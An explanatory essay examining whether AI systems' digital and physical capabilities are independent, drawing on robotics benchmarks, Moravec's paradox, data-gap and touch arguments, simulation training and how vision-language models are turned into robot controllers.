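# Digital and physical AI capabilities: how independent they are and where they overlap

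## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The skills of an artificial intelligence (AI) system fall roughly into two kinds. Digital capability is skill at tasks whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, such as writing code, proving theorems or booking a flight on a website. Physical capability is skill at tasks that require sensing, moving or changing objects in the world. As of late 2026, AI models prove famous theorems, but Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best of them failed to put a single item of laundry into a simulated washing machine. Some forecasters infer from gaps like this that the two kinds of capability are independent, so rapid progress on digital work is no reason to expect capable robots soon. If they are right, many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people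 across a very wide range of tasks) rest on the wrong evidence, at least when those tasks include physical work.

The laundry result concerns general-purpose language models, but other machines do handle laundry. The startup Sunday Robotics says its wheeled home robot, Memo, folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate in homes it had never entered (News Anyway, *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success*, 2026). Memo learned from people wearing sensor gloves and then from the mistakes of a fleet of robots in the company's offices. No one has claimed that it can do mathematics. Whether digital and physical skill go together therefore depends a good deal on which machines one compares.

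### Where the line runs between digital and physical

OpenAI had to separate digital from physical work when it built GDPval, a test of AI on paid professional work. It used O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. OpenAI classed a task as physical if it requires action in the physical world, and an occupation as mainly knowledge work if at least 60% of its tasks are not physical. The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (2025), reports that GPT-4o, a language model, classified the tasks, and that the percentage gives more weight to tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job. The labels agree fairly well with an older classification by economists, since the digital share of a job rises with its non-routine cognitive content and falls with its manual content. But up to 40% of a "digital" occupation, by weight, can be physical, so a prediction that AI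 will take over the whole occupation is partly a prediction about robots.

Driving is hard to classify as digital or physical. A self-driving system takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking commands, all through a computer, but its success depends on where the car ends up. Driving is therefore a physical task, and *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) accordingly counts self-driving cars as "embodied AI" alongside robots. But driving is an unusual physical task, because a car has only a few controls and normally touches nothing but the road. Good driving is therefore weak evidence that a system could handle dishes.

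When a model talks someone through repairing a tap by telephone, its task is digital, although the repair is physical. The model takes in and produces only words, while the person sees the tap, handles it and feels how hard to turn the wrench. Simulated robots are harder to classify because everything in a simulated kitchen is inside a computer. A test in simulation is evidence of physical capability only to the extent that the simulated plates slip, collide and break as real ones do.

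### Three claims under one word

"Orthogonal" comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without changing its position on the other. Applied to capabilities, it means that knowing how good or how fast an AI is at one kind of task gives no information about the other kind. This has nothing to do with the "orthogonality thesis" in AI safety, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent. Taken strictly, the word implies a relation of exactly zero, which almost any body of data would refute. The version worth testing is that the relation is too weak to be of use. Even then, people use the word for three different claims:

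(a) Independence across systems: at a given time, a model that is better at digital tasks is no better at physical ones.

(b) Causal independence: over time, advances in digital capability do not cause advances in physical capability.

(c) Forecasting independence: news about one gives a forecaster no reason to move the expected date of the other.

Independence across systems can hold while causal independence fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose three language models score 40, 60 and 80 on a coding test, and each steers a robot arm successfully in 5 attempts out of 100. Across these models, coding skill does not predict robot skill. Now suppose a robotics firm has the best coder of the three write simulated kitchens for its robot to practise in, and within a year the robot goes from loading 20 dishwashers in 100 to loading 60. A rival firm with an identical robot writes its simulations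 by hand and goes from 20 to 30. The language model is still no better at steering an arm, but its coding skill accounts for 30 points of the first firm's 40-point gain, an effect that comparing the three models' scores would not reveal.

Conversely, coding and robot skill may rise together across laboratories only because richer laboratories buy more computing power and data for both, with neither skill helping the other. In that case, halting coding research would not affect robot skill.

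Forecasting independence is the claim that E[*T* | *N*] = E[*T*], where *T* is the date at which robots reach some standard and *N* is a piece of news about digital AI. In other words, the expected date is the same with or without the news. This does not follow from either of the other claims. A surprising jump in coding might be evidence that computing power is cheaper than people thought, which would bring the expected date forward even if coding itself did nothing for robots. An advance with a large causal effect on robots might also leave the forecast unchanged, if the forecaster had already expected it. The effect of the news also depends on what else the forecaster has seen. A coding score may add little to what they learned from last month's robot tests.

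Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, examined the claim that once AI can do most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow within a few years at most. This claim directly opposes independence. Robots would follow quickly because such an AI would speed up work on robot software and possibly hardware, and because investors would spend heavily once the goal seemed near. The post itself calls this reasoning handwaving. However, the reasoning could hold even if every language model remained very bad at controlling robots, so the laundry result alone cannot refute it.

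### The layers of a physical task

Digital and physical capabilities may be independent in one part of a physical task but not in another, so it helps to divide a task into parts. Loading a dishwasher, for example, has four layers: the body and its sensors, low-level control, single skills such as grasping, and planning.

A robot first needs a good enough body, which includes motors, joints, fingers, cameras and sometimes touch sensors. Roboticists can test the body by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. If a person can load a dishwasher through the robot's cameras and grippers but the robot cannot do it on its own, the problem is the control rather than the hardware. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake argues on these grounds that present hardware is exceptional and that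 anyone who blames it is making excuses. Other experts in the same article want better touch sensors, and hands that are strong but light and yielding. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant leans towards seeing robots' brains as a bigger obstacle than their bodies, but allows that robot thumbs may lack dexterity and feedback. Teleoperation cannot fully settle the question, because a success shows only that the body is good enough for that task at the speed the person managed.

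Low-level control is the fast, continuous choice of joint positions and forces. It keeps the robot upright as it leans over the open door and lets it grip a wet plate firmly enough to hold it without cracking it. Speed is one obstacle for language models. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while current models manage 0.2 to 0.4, which is at least 200 times too slow. The delay matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, because it does not fall over. Force is another obstacle. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that videos and human demonstrations lack much of the information needed for intelligent force control.

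Robot makers usually use a separate, smaller network for this layer. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one for the company's humanoid, a controller that was trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion and on practice in simulation, and that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. According to Alex Knowledge Base's summary of the design, also titled *Introducing Helix 02*, this controller issues 1,000 commands a second, beneath a second network that sets joint targets 200 times a second and a slower one that handles language and goals.

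Single skills are short actions with a purpose, such as grasping a plate, sliding out the rack or turning a cup over. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* lists what makes them hard. Dishes come in cluttered stacks, the robot often has to turn them or pass them from one hand to the other, and the rack leaves room for errors of only about a centimetre. The language models in the laundry test also got stuck on grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the simulated robot balanced for them, and that every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. That method works for a box but would help little with a plate in the middle of a stack.

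Planning covers the order of the steps, where each item belongs, and what to do when the rack is full. It is the layer closest to what language models already do. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the idea to SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model split a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag before going to the spill, and left the movements to other software. General-purpose models are now taking on some of the work left to specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also specifies the gripper's positions, though it pauses for seconds between movements.

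Failures in the lower layers compound over long tasks. Hsu (2026) points out in *Frontier Systems for the Physical World* that a robot with a 95% success rate at each step completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. A planner that detects a dropped fork and tries again can recover from some of these failures, which is one way digital skill might help a robot with unreliable physical skills.

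### How robots learn

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder, so it can take pictures as well as text as input; it answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further on robot data to output movements. Google DeepMind introduced the type in 2023. Its head of robotics, Carolina Parada, told Quanta Magazine that such a model can go from the words "I'm thirsty" to the steps of finding and picking up a drink, which engineers previously had to program by hand. VLAs are the most direct attempt at transfer between digital and physical tasks, where transfer means that skill learned on one kind of task improves performance on another.

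"Robot foundation model" is a broader term that covers any model developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks, including many that are not VLAs. Hsu, who writes for an investment firm, describes GEN-1, a model that the company Generalist trained from scratch on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, mostly recorded by devices people wore while doing everyday tasks. GEN-1 is not built on a VLM. If models like it did as well as VLAs trained on the same amount of robot data, that would mean robots gain little from what a VLM has learned on the internet.

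Developers of language models found trillions of words online, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, so companies have to produce the data. One way is teleoperation, in which a person does chores by controlling a robot, which produces recordings that robots can learn from. Teleoperation can also confuse viewers about what a robot can do by itself. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls the home robot Neo during some of its chores. A video of such a chore shows the person's skill, so Epoch AI, a research group, excludes teleoperated and scripted machines from its assessment of what autonomous robots can do.

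Simulation is the cheaper way to train a robot. A robot can practise in a physics program far more often than a real machine could. The loss in performance when a skill learned in simulation moves to a real robot is called the sim-to-real gap. Ai2, a research institute, announced models that learned entirely in simulation and then worked on real robots with no further data. But the gap can have unexpected causes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how one company simulated a warehouse in which workers always walked to the nearest robot; real workers did not, and the robots performed much worse. Simulators matter to the causal claim because they are software, which models that are good at coding can write.

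### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can test independence across systems by giving the same models digital and physical tests and comparing the rankings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) did this for 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding and robot control, where 1 would mean the same order on both and 0 would mean no relation. This is strong evidence against independence, but part of the correlation is expected because these models control robots by writing code. The sample also does not include specialised robot models, many of which write no code and would lower the correlation.

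Changes from one model to the next fit the pattern less well. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the average coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating rose by 70 points. On Playground's scale, a 70-point gain multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about 1.5. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by only 7, while the robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies the odds by about six. Playground suspects that laboratories have begun training models specifically for robots, but its public data cannot confirm this.

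A single correlation can also hide different relations at different layers. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra did very well where the task needed general knowledge and badly where it needed precision, and Understanding Robots found the opposite pattern in the best specialised models. Which kind of model scores higher overall therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A more informative test holds the task fixed and changes what the model has to control. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a November 2026 test that did this with 16 complete work routines in simulation. The best model finished 5 routines with free-floating grippers, but none of the nine models finished any with a simulated robot that had a torso and two arms. Planning was evidently good enough for those five routines, and the difficulty was in the body and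 its control, though the free-floating version also had a movable camera, which may explain some of the difference.

A test of causal independence compares outcomes with and without the digital ingredient. A training experiment can compare two robot models that differ only in whether they start from a VLM. An uplift trial can give AI help to only some of the people programming a robot. Anthropic chose a four-legged robot for Project Fetch, an uplift trial, partly because its Claude models could not yet train a controller for such a robot on their own. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the human teams had completed. It still struggled to move a beach ball precisely, and none of the tasks involved low-level control. Such results can show that digital skill speeds up robot programming,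 but not how much progress in robotics is limited by programming.

Company decisions are weaker evidence. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team in 2026 and moved the researchers into its main research group. The company's stated reason was that general models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved directly usable on robots. A company that believed digital and physical capabilities were causally independent would be unlikely to reorganise this way. But OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, and unwire.hk mentions a reported quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion.

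Trends over time are evidence about forecasting independence, but they are easy to misread because any two quantities that both rise will correlate, whatever the cause. A better test is whether an unexpected acceleration in digital work regularly comes before one in physical work. Deployed robots and vehicles show what works outside the laboratory, but this evidence is delayed because a machine in use today may run on methods older than the latest language models. Surveys and forecasting markets record only what people believe. If the same people predict earlier dates for robots whenever a model proves a theorem, they do not regard digital and physical capabilities as independent, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether they are right.

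## Theoretical arguments for and against independence

Four common arguments from first principles favour independence, and they make predictions that the tests can check. They hold that evolution made physical skills harder than they look, and that robots have too little data, cannot practise cheaply, and lack good hands and a sense of touch. Each argument applies to only some layers of a physical task. Even a sound argument that robotics is difficult does not by itself show that digital progress doesn't help robots.

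### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was writing against a prejudice of the time. In a passage that *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints, he recalled that some builders of reasoning programs in the early 1970s had blamed the poor state of robotics on the intellectual abilities of the people it attracted. His own explanation was evolution, and it amounts to this argument:

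- Premise 1: The longer evolution has worked on a skill, the harder it is for engineers to reproduce.
- Premise 2: Evolution has worked on sensing and movement for up to a billion years, and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.
- Conclusion: Machines will master abstract thought long before they master sensing and movement.

On this view, people see and walk so well that they do not notice how difficult these tasks are, and reasoning seems hard only because people are bad at it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about chess, which is not especially difficult as a computation, although even the best human players cannot match computers at it.

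The conclusion is about the order in which machines acquire skills, not whether those skills are independent. Machines could master reasoning first and then use it to learn movement faster. Ruling that out requires a further premise, that reasoning contributes nothing to movement, which Moravec did not supply. He thought human reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. That makes thought depend on movement but leaves open whether movement benefits from thought. Models can prove theorems without ever having had a body, which suggests that this dependence is weaker in machines than he thought it was in people.

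The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that no one has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose 100 tasks are split evenly into four groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are then unrelated, but excluding the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both leaves a perfect negative relation.

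Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning predate Moravec's book, and according to the essay the main thing missing was the use of graphics chips to run it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes a rival rule of thumb from the deep-learning pioneer Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. A forecaster can defend either rule by choosing examples, such as recognising a face for Ng's or picking up a wet glass for Moravec's.

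Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, came closer to a systematic treatment. People should differ more in skills that evolution has had little time to optimise, and they do differ much more in mathematics than in basic movement. Schaal used language models to score 19,000 job tasks from the O*NET database on this variation and three other factors, including how much digital data exists for each task. Management and science jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Using O*NET avoids the worst of the selection problem because researchers did not pick the tasks for their interest, although the database leaves out tasks that nobody is paid to do, such as playing tic-tac-toe. But the scores are the theory's predictions, and Schaal checked them mainly against other exposure indices, without measuring how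 well AI does the tasks.

The objection refutes the paradox as a general law, but it is weaker against the narrower observation that machines are better at chess than at washing dishes. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the paradox is undeniable and that its explanation is a separate matter. However, as Lambert (2023) points out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, the paradox rests on observation rather than theory, which makes it a poor basis for predicting how long the gap will last. Moravec's examples also involve low-level control and single skills. Planning is a kind of reasoning, so the paradox predicts that it should be easy for machines.

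### The data gap

Goldberg's own argument is about data, and it does not depend on evolution. He set it out in an editorial, Goldberg (2025), *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*:

- Premise 1: VLMs became capable by training on so much text and imagery that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view it.
- Premise 2: A general-purpose robot will need a comparable amount of data that pairs video with motor commands.
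- Premise 3: The largest dataset of that kind holds about one year.
- Conclusion: At the rate at which people now collect robot data, general-purpose robots are a very long way off.

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It comes from converting tokens, the word fragments and image pieces that models train on, into time. Goldberg does not give his conversion rate, but *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) does a similar calculation with 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or 23,400 tokens an hour. At this rate, 100,000 years of reading without sleep covers about 20 trillion tokens, a realistic size for the training text of a large model. Sawtell-Rickson starts from fewer tokens and gets 20,000 years. Goldberg is also inconsistent about what he counted, since in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't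 advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes the figure as the time needed to read the internet's text alone.

The gap would close faster if many robots collected data at once. In the same interview, Goldberg says that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight more hours of data, but that is the yield of one robot. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, a schedule Epoch AI has also considered, they would log 10,000 × 20 × 365 = 73 million hours a year. At 8,760 hours per year, that is about 8,300 years of experience, so the fleet would close the gap in 12 years. With 100,000 robots, it would take 1.2 years.

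This calculation is valid only if Goldberg's years are also round-the-clock years. For the robot data, they seem to be. According to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours for its first foundation model, π0. That is 1.14 round-the-clock years, which matches Goldberg's "about one year", or five working years of 2,000 hours each. He does not specify what he means by a year of reading. If he meant a person who reads for eight hours a day, the gap would be only 292 million hours, and 10,000 robots would close it in four years, so the uncertainty about units favours the reply.

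Goldberg's talk announcement for MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar* (2025) gives the data gap as a ratio of 100,000 to one, which matches his figure of 100,000 years only as long as the largest robot dataset holds one year of data. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), frontier systems are now reported to use 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data or more. GEN-1's half a million hours of data equal 57 years, though most of those hours come from people, not robots.

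A more serious problem is that some hours of experience are more useful than others. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of real robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is over twenty times the teleoperation dataset he had in mind, but it has not produced a robot that can cook. The Hindustan Times describes a startup, Asimov, that sends a cleaner covered in sensors to customers' homes. The first visit is free, but Asimov charges for later ones because repeat data is worth less. Robots are also three to ten times slower than people, according to Epoch AI, so they complete fewer actions per hour.

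It Can Think tries to allow for some of this. The post counts one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second, because successive frames are nearly identical. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous operation to collect 2 trillion tokens, the post's figure for the language model Llama 2. The post raises this to 70,000 years to account for wasted time, then divides by 1,000 robots to get 70 years. It then assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every robot year, and divides by ten twice to get 0.7 years. But one robot year plus ten years of simulation and ten years of video makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the answer on these assumptions should be about 3.3 years. That is still short for a project the post estimates would cost around a billion dollars. The post also concedes that simulation and video may be poor substitutes if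 the hard part is the contact between gripper and object.

Premise 2 is the weakest part of Goldberg's argument, because no one knows how much data a robot needs. He told 80,000 Hours that movement should need more than language. A sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from some 20,000 common words, he argued, while a hand has about 20 degrees of freedom, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each. But the number of possible sentences also grows exponentially with their length. There are about 10^86 strings of 20 words from that vocabulary, compared with 10^40 hand poses if each of 20 joints can take 100 positions. Joints vary continuously, so the number of poses is actually infinite, but few tasks need infinite precision. Counting possibilities therefore does not show that movement needs more data. It might equally need less, if a robot starts from a VLM that can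 already recognize a cup.

The fleet reply is also circular, because nobody will buy 100,000 robots that cannot yet do much. Goldberg proposes combining learning with traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough to be commercially useful at one job and collect data while doing it. He gives Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorters as examples. He expects general-purpose robots eventually. His argument concerns single skills and their low-level control. It hardly applies to planning, since the web is full of instructions for tasks such as cooking dinner, and it does not concern the robot's body.

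### Practice, checking and simulation

Data is only part of how language models improved. They also learn by attempting problems and finding out whether they succeeded, and people who expect robots to lag often point to this difference:

- Premise 1: AI improves fastest where it can attempt a task millions of times with an automatic check on each attempt.
- Premise 2: Code and proofs allow this, because a computer can run a test or check a proof for almost nothing.
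- Premise 3: Physical tasks do not, because each attempt takes real time.
- Conclusion: The training methods behind recent digital progress will not produce similar progress on physical tasks.

In The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chip company NVIDIA, lists time, wear, safety and resets as the drawbacks of learning in the real world. A reset means returning objects to their starting positions before the robot tries again, such as putting a plate back in the sink. NVIDIA's research digest *R²D²* adds that real-world data is biased towards normal conditions, since no one can safely stage high-speed collisions for a robot to learn from.

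The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it divides tasks by whether their results can be checked, not by whether they are digital or physical. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of law, where the work is entirely digital but a model cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which were good. Conversely, a computer can check whether a graphics card sits properly in its slot. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes a 2026 system in which software reset the scene and verified each result while coding agents rewrote the control program between physical trials. A single agent needed close to five hours to solve a task, and eight working in parallel needed about two, which leaves time for far fewer than millions of trials. The reported success rate was 99%, but this allowed up to eight attempts at each subtask,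 so it does not mean that the robot nearly always succeeded the first time. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight attempts, although in this system each retry drew on the last failure.

Simulation is the stronger reply, because it makes physical attempts almost as easy to repeat as digital ones. Understanding AI explains how Figure taught its humanoid to walk. Engineers built a copy of the robot in a physics program and had it try to walk millions of times. The program scored each attempt, and training adjusted the robot's network to score higher. Figure reported that the simulation provided years of practice in a few hours, and a real robot walked once the company loaded the finished network onto it. Mobility was one of the two skills Moravec had called difficult or impossible.

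The same method works much less well for hands, and Goldberg's editorial explains why. For walking, the simulator mostly needs to get the robot's weight and the ground roughly right. Grasping depends on shifting contact between edges and surfaces, on tiny deformations, and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Engineers can hardly measure these things, let alone model them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. This difficulty is the main source of the sim-to-real gap. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly varies simulated conditions such as friction, weight and lighting so that real conditions fall within the range the robot has practised on. It helps when engineers are unsure of a value, but not when the simulator leaves out an effect.

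Even a successful transfer can be brittle. Fan calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a robot that performs a practised routine perfectly but falls when it meets a kerb or a small child. The robot has learned the moves without learning to react to its surroundings. This is one reason videos of backflips are poor evidence of general physical skill.

Engineers can add random kerbs to the simulator, but they cannot think of everything. World models are an attempt to avoid writing the simulator by hand. These networks learn from video to predict what a scene will look like after a given action. NVIDIA's DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video before it was adjusted to any particular robot, and it can run for over a minute at ten frames a second. But it predicts images, which do not show how hard a hand is squeezing a glass. World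 models also do badly on situations unlike their training data, so someone still has to record those.

The gap appears to be narrowing. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers now use simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Docca writes for NVIDIA, which makes simulation tools, but Ai2's simulation-trained models also suggest that the gap is narrowing. This progress counts against causal independence to the extent that coding models help build the simulators.

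The feedback argument is therefore weak for balance and walking. It remains strong for skills that need delicate contact and, though people seldom mention it, for the robot's hardware. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. Testing that many at one bend a second takes 231 days, and a better language model does not shorten the test.

### Touch and hardware

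The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, in which case having more of it will not help. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete for money with humanoids, but the argument stands or falls on its premises:

- Premise 1: Learning from raw data succeeded for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture those signals and keep the parts that matter.
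- Premise 2: No one has comparable technology for touch.
- Premise 3: Human dexterity depends on touch.
- Conclusion: Robots that learn from video and recorded hand motions will not become dexterous, however much of it they have.

To support the first premise, Brooks points out that speech recognition relies on processing that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over narrow lines, and that image networks copy features of the visual cortex. Language models start from text already split into tokens, and writing is an old technology for storing speech. By contrast, people have never had a way to record a touch and play it back to someone else.

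Part of his evidence for the third premise is that the smooth skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with some 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly, gives up on picking up a fallen match, and takes about four times as long.

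But the woman in the videos still lights the match with numb fingertips, so they show that fingertip touch makes a person much faster, not that the task requires it. Some people who have lost an arm learn to farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Brooks can answer that the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and could sense the force in her muscles, while a robot trained on video has neither. She also didn't have to learn the task while numb.

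A better reply to Brooks is that robots with simple grippers can already do some dexterous tasks. In a debate at a 2025 robotics conference, reported in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness, and to recover from its mistakes. Brooks cites fifteen household challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed for humanoids in 2025, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. These were demonstrations, and Holson has since posted harder challenges, but the results suggest that many tasks people do by touch can also be done by sight. This weakens Brooks's argument more for household chores than for work that a robot must do by feel,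 such as reaching a connector behind a panel.

The second premise may not hold for long either. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove that controls a robot hand mounted beside it. The robot's fingers have touch sensors, so the recording pairs each movement with what the fingers touched. Brooks considers this a step in the right direction but a long way from human touch.

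Robot hardware has problems with hands, power, heat and safety. According to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, slightly more than a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip. However, no robot hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors do not survive heavy use. Strong motors drain the battery and generate heat, and a human-sized robot already produces about twice as much heat as a person. Humanoids are also harder to make safe than cars. A car can usually brake when something goes wrong, but a humanoid that freezes may fall on someone or leave a pan on the stove.

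The catalogue only partly supports independence, because digital agents share several of the problems on it, including planning, making sense of a cluttered scene, knowing what the person wants and cooperating with others. Digital progress helps least with strength, endurance and durable hands, which have been improving for other reasons. The Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, and it credits the drone industry for better small motors and electric cars for better batteries. Progress on robot bodies has therefore had causes that have little to do with language models, which is roughly what causal independence predicts. Brooks's argument extends this to low-level control and to single skills that depend on feel.

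### Reasons to expect overlap

The simplest argument for overlap is that both fields use the same learning methods, so robots should benefit if laboratories keep improving those methods for language. Even Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, accepts that both depend on deep learning and reinforcement learning. The blog post *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024) describes the writer's job at a robotics company, much of which involves software that stores recordings and feeds them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Builders of language models face similar problems, including how to tell whether a model knows what it is doing. Tedrake goes further and says that robots trained on enough data become surprisingly robust, as language and vision models did.

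Others in the debate doubted that the resemblance is so close. Aude Billard argued that robotics differs fundamentally because real-world data is scarce and tasks vary without limit, and Leslie Kaelbling warned that systems without an underlying model may work until they suddenly fail. Tedrake himself added that language models alone are not enough, and that robots also need force and touch sensors. Shared methods are also hard to use as a forecast, because robotics has already adopted the transformer and gained much of the benefit. Future spillover depends on whether new methods solve problems that robots have. For example, a cheaper way to train large networks would help both fields, but a better way to check proofs would help robots very little.

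Common sense links digital and physical capabilities more directly. A robot tidying a kitchen has to know that milk goes in the fridge and that a knife should not go in a toddler's drawer. Text and pictures contain this knowledge, and a model that has learned it for digital tasks can use it to plan physical ones. Researchers once listed common sense among the things machines could not acquire, and early language models did make odd mistakes. *On logic and generative AI* describes how Google's Gemini failed two questions about everyday physics in 2024 and did better on both when asked again in early May.

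Lambert objects that a language model can tell a robot how objects relate to one another but not what voltages will move its arm. This is right about low-level control, but it does not make the model's knowledge useless. A robot must both plan a task and execute the plan correctly, so the two success rates multiply. A hypothetical robot that plans correctly 50% of the time and executes 10% of its correct plans completes 5% of its tasks. If its planning improved to 95%, it would complete 9.5%. If it could already execute 90% of its correct plans, the same improvement would raise its completion rate from 45% to about 86%. Digital progress can therefore look irrelevant to robots for years and become valuable once they execute plans reliably. Common sense applies mainly to planning, but it also helps somewhat with individual skills, such as picking up a hot pan by its handle.

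Office work and manual trades both rely heavily on tacit skill, meaning know-how that people cannot put into words, such as a plumber's sense that a thread is about to strip. People often cite tacit skill as a reason why AI will struggle with manual trades. One counterargument is that an AI able to do every remote job would have had to acquire the tacit skill in office work, so it should be able to acquire the manual kind too. Schaal's scores give some support to the premise that office work is rich in tacit skill, since the tasks of better-paid occupations involve more tacit knowledge.

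The step from office skill to manual skill is more doubtful. A model can learn an editor's judgement from thousands of corrected drafts, but the plumber's feel for the thread leaves no record, which is again Brooks's point about touch. The argument also depends on whether "every remote job" includes jobs such as operating a crane or a robot arm from an office. If it does, an AI that does every remote job can operate machines by definition, and the argument assumes its conclusion. If it does not, the AI may have learned to negotiate contracts without learning to react to a slipping load. The argument is most convincing for planning and for judgements a robot can make by sight, such as whether a joint looks sound. It gives little reason to expect fast, precise control of force, and no reason to expect better robot hands.

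## Training experiments: what a robot gains from a model trained on text and images

Training experiments can test whether what a model learned from text and images improves a robot's movements as well as its plans. Researchers keep the demonstrations and training method fixed and change only the starting model. If digital and physical capability were causally independent, this change would not affect the robot's performance.

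### How a VLM becomes a VLA

The idea goes back to *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which divided robot movements into discrete steps and represented them as tokens, so that a vision-language model (VLM) could output movements in the same way as words. The aim was to carry knowledge from the web over to robot control.

Many later VLAs instead add a network that outputs continuous numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, used a very simple version, which works like this:

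1. A camera image goes into the VLM's vision encoder, the part that converts an image into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words.
2. The instruction, such as "pick up cube", follows as text. After it comes one extra token that stands for no word. As the VLM processes the sequence, its internal representation of this token comes to hold information about the next movement.
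3. A small added network converts that representation into the next few movements: how far to move and turn the gripper, and whether to open or close it.
4. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, takes a new image and repeats the process.

The added network is tiny. With Qwen2.5VL-7B, one of the VLMs in the study, it has 11.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 8.3 billion in total. Almost everything the robot can do therefore depends on the VLM and how training changes it.

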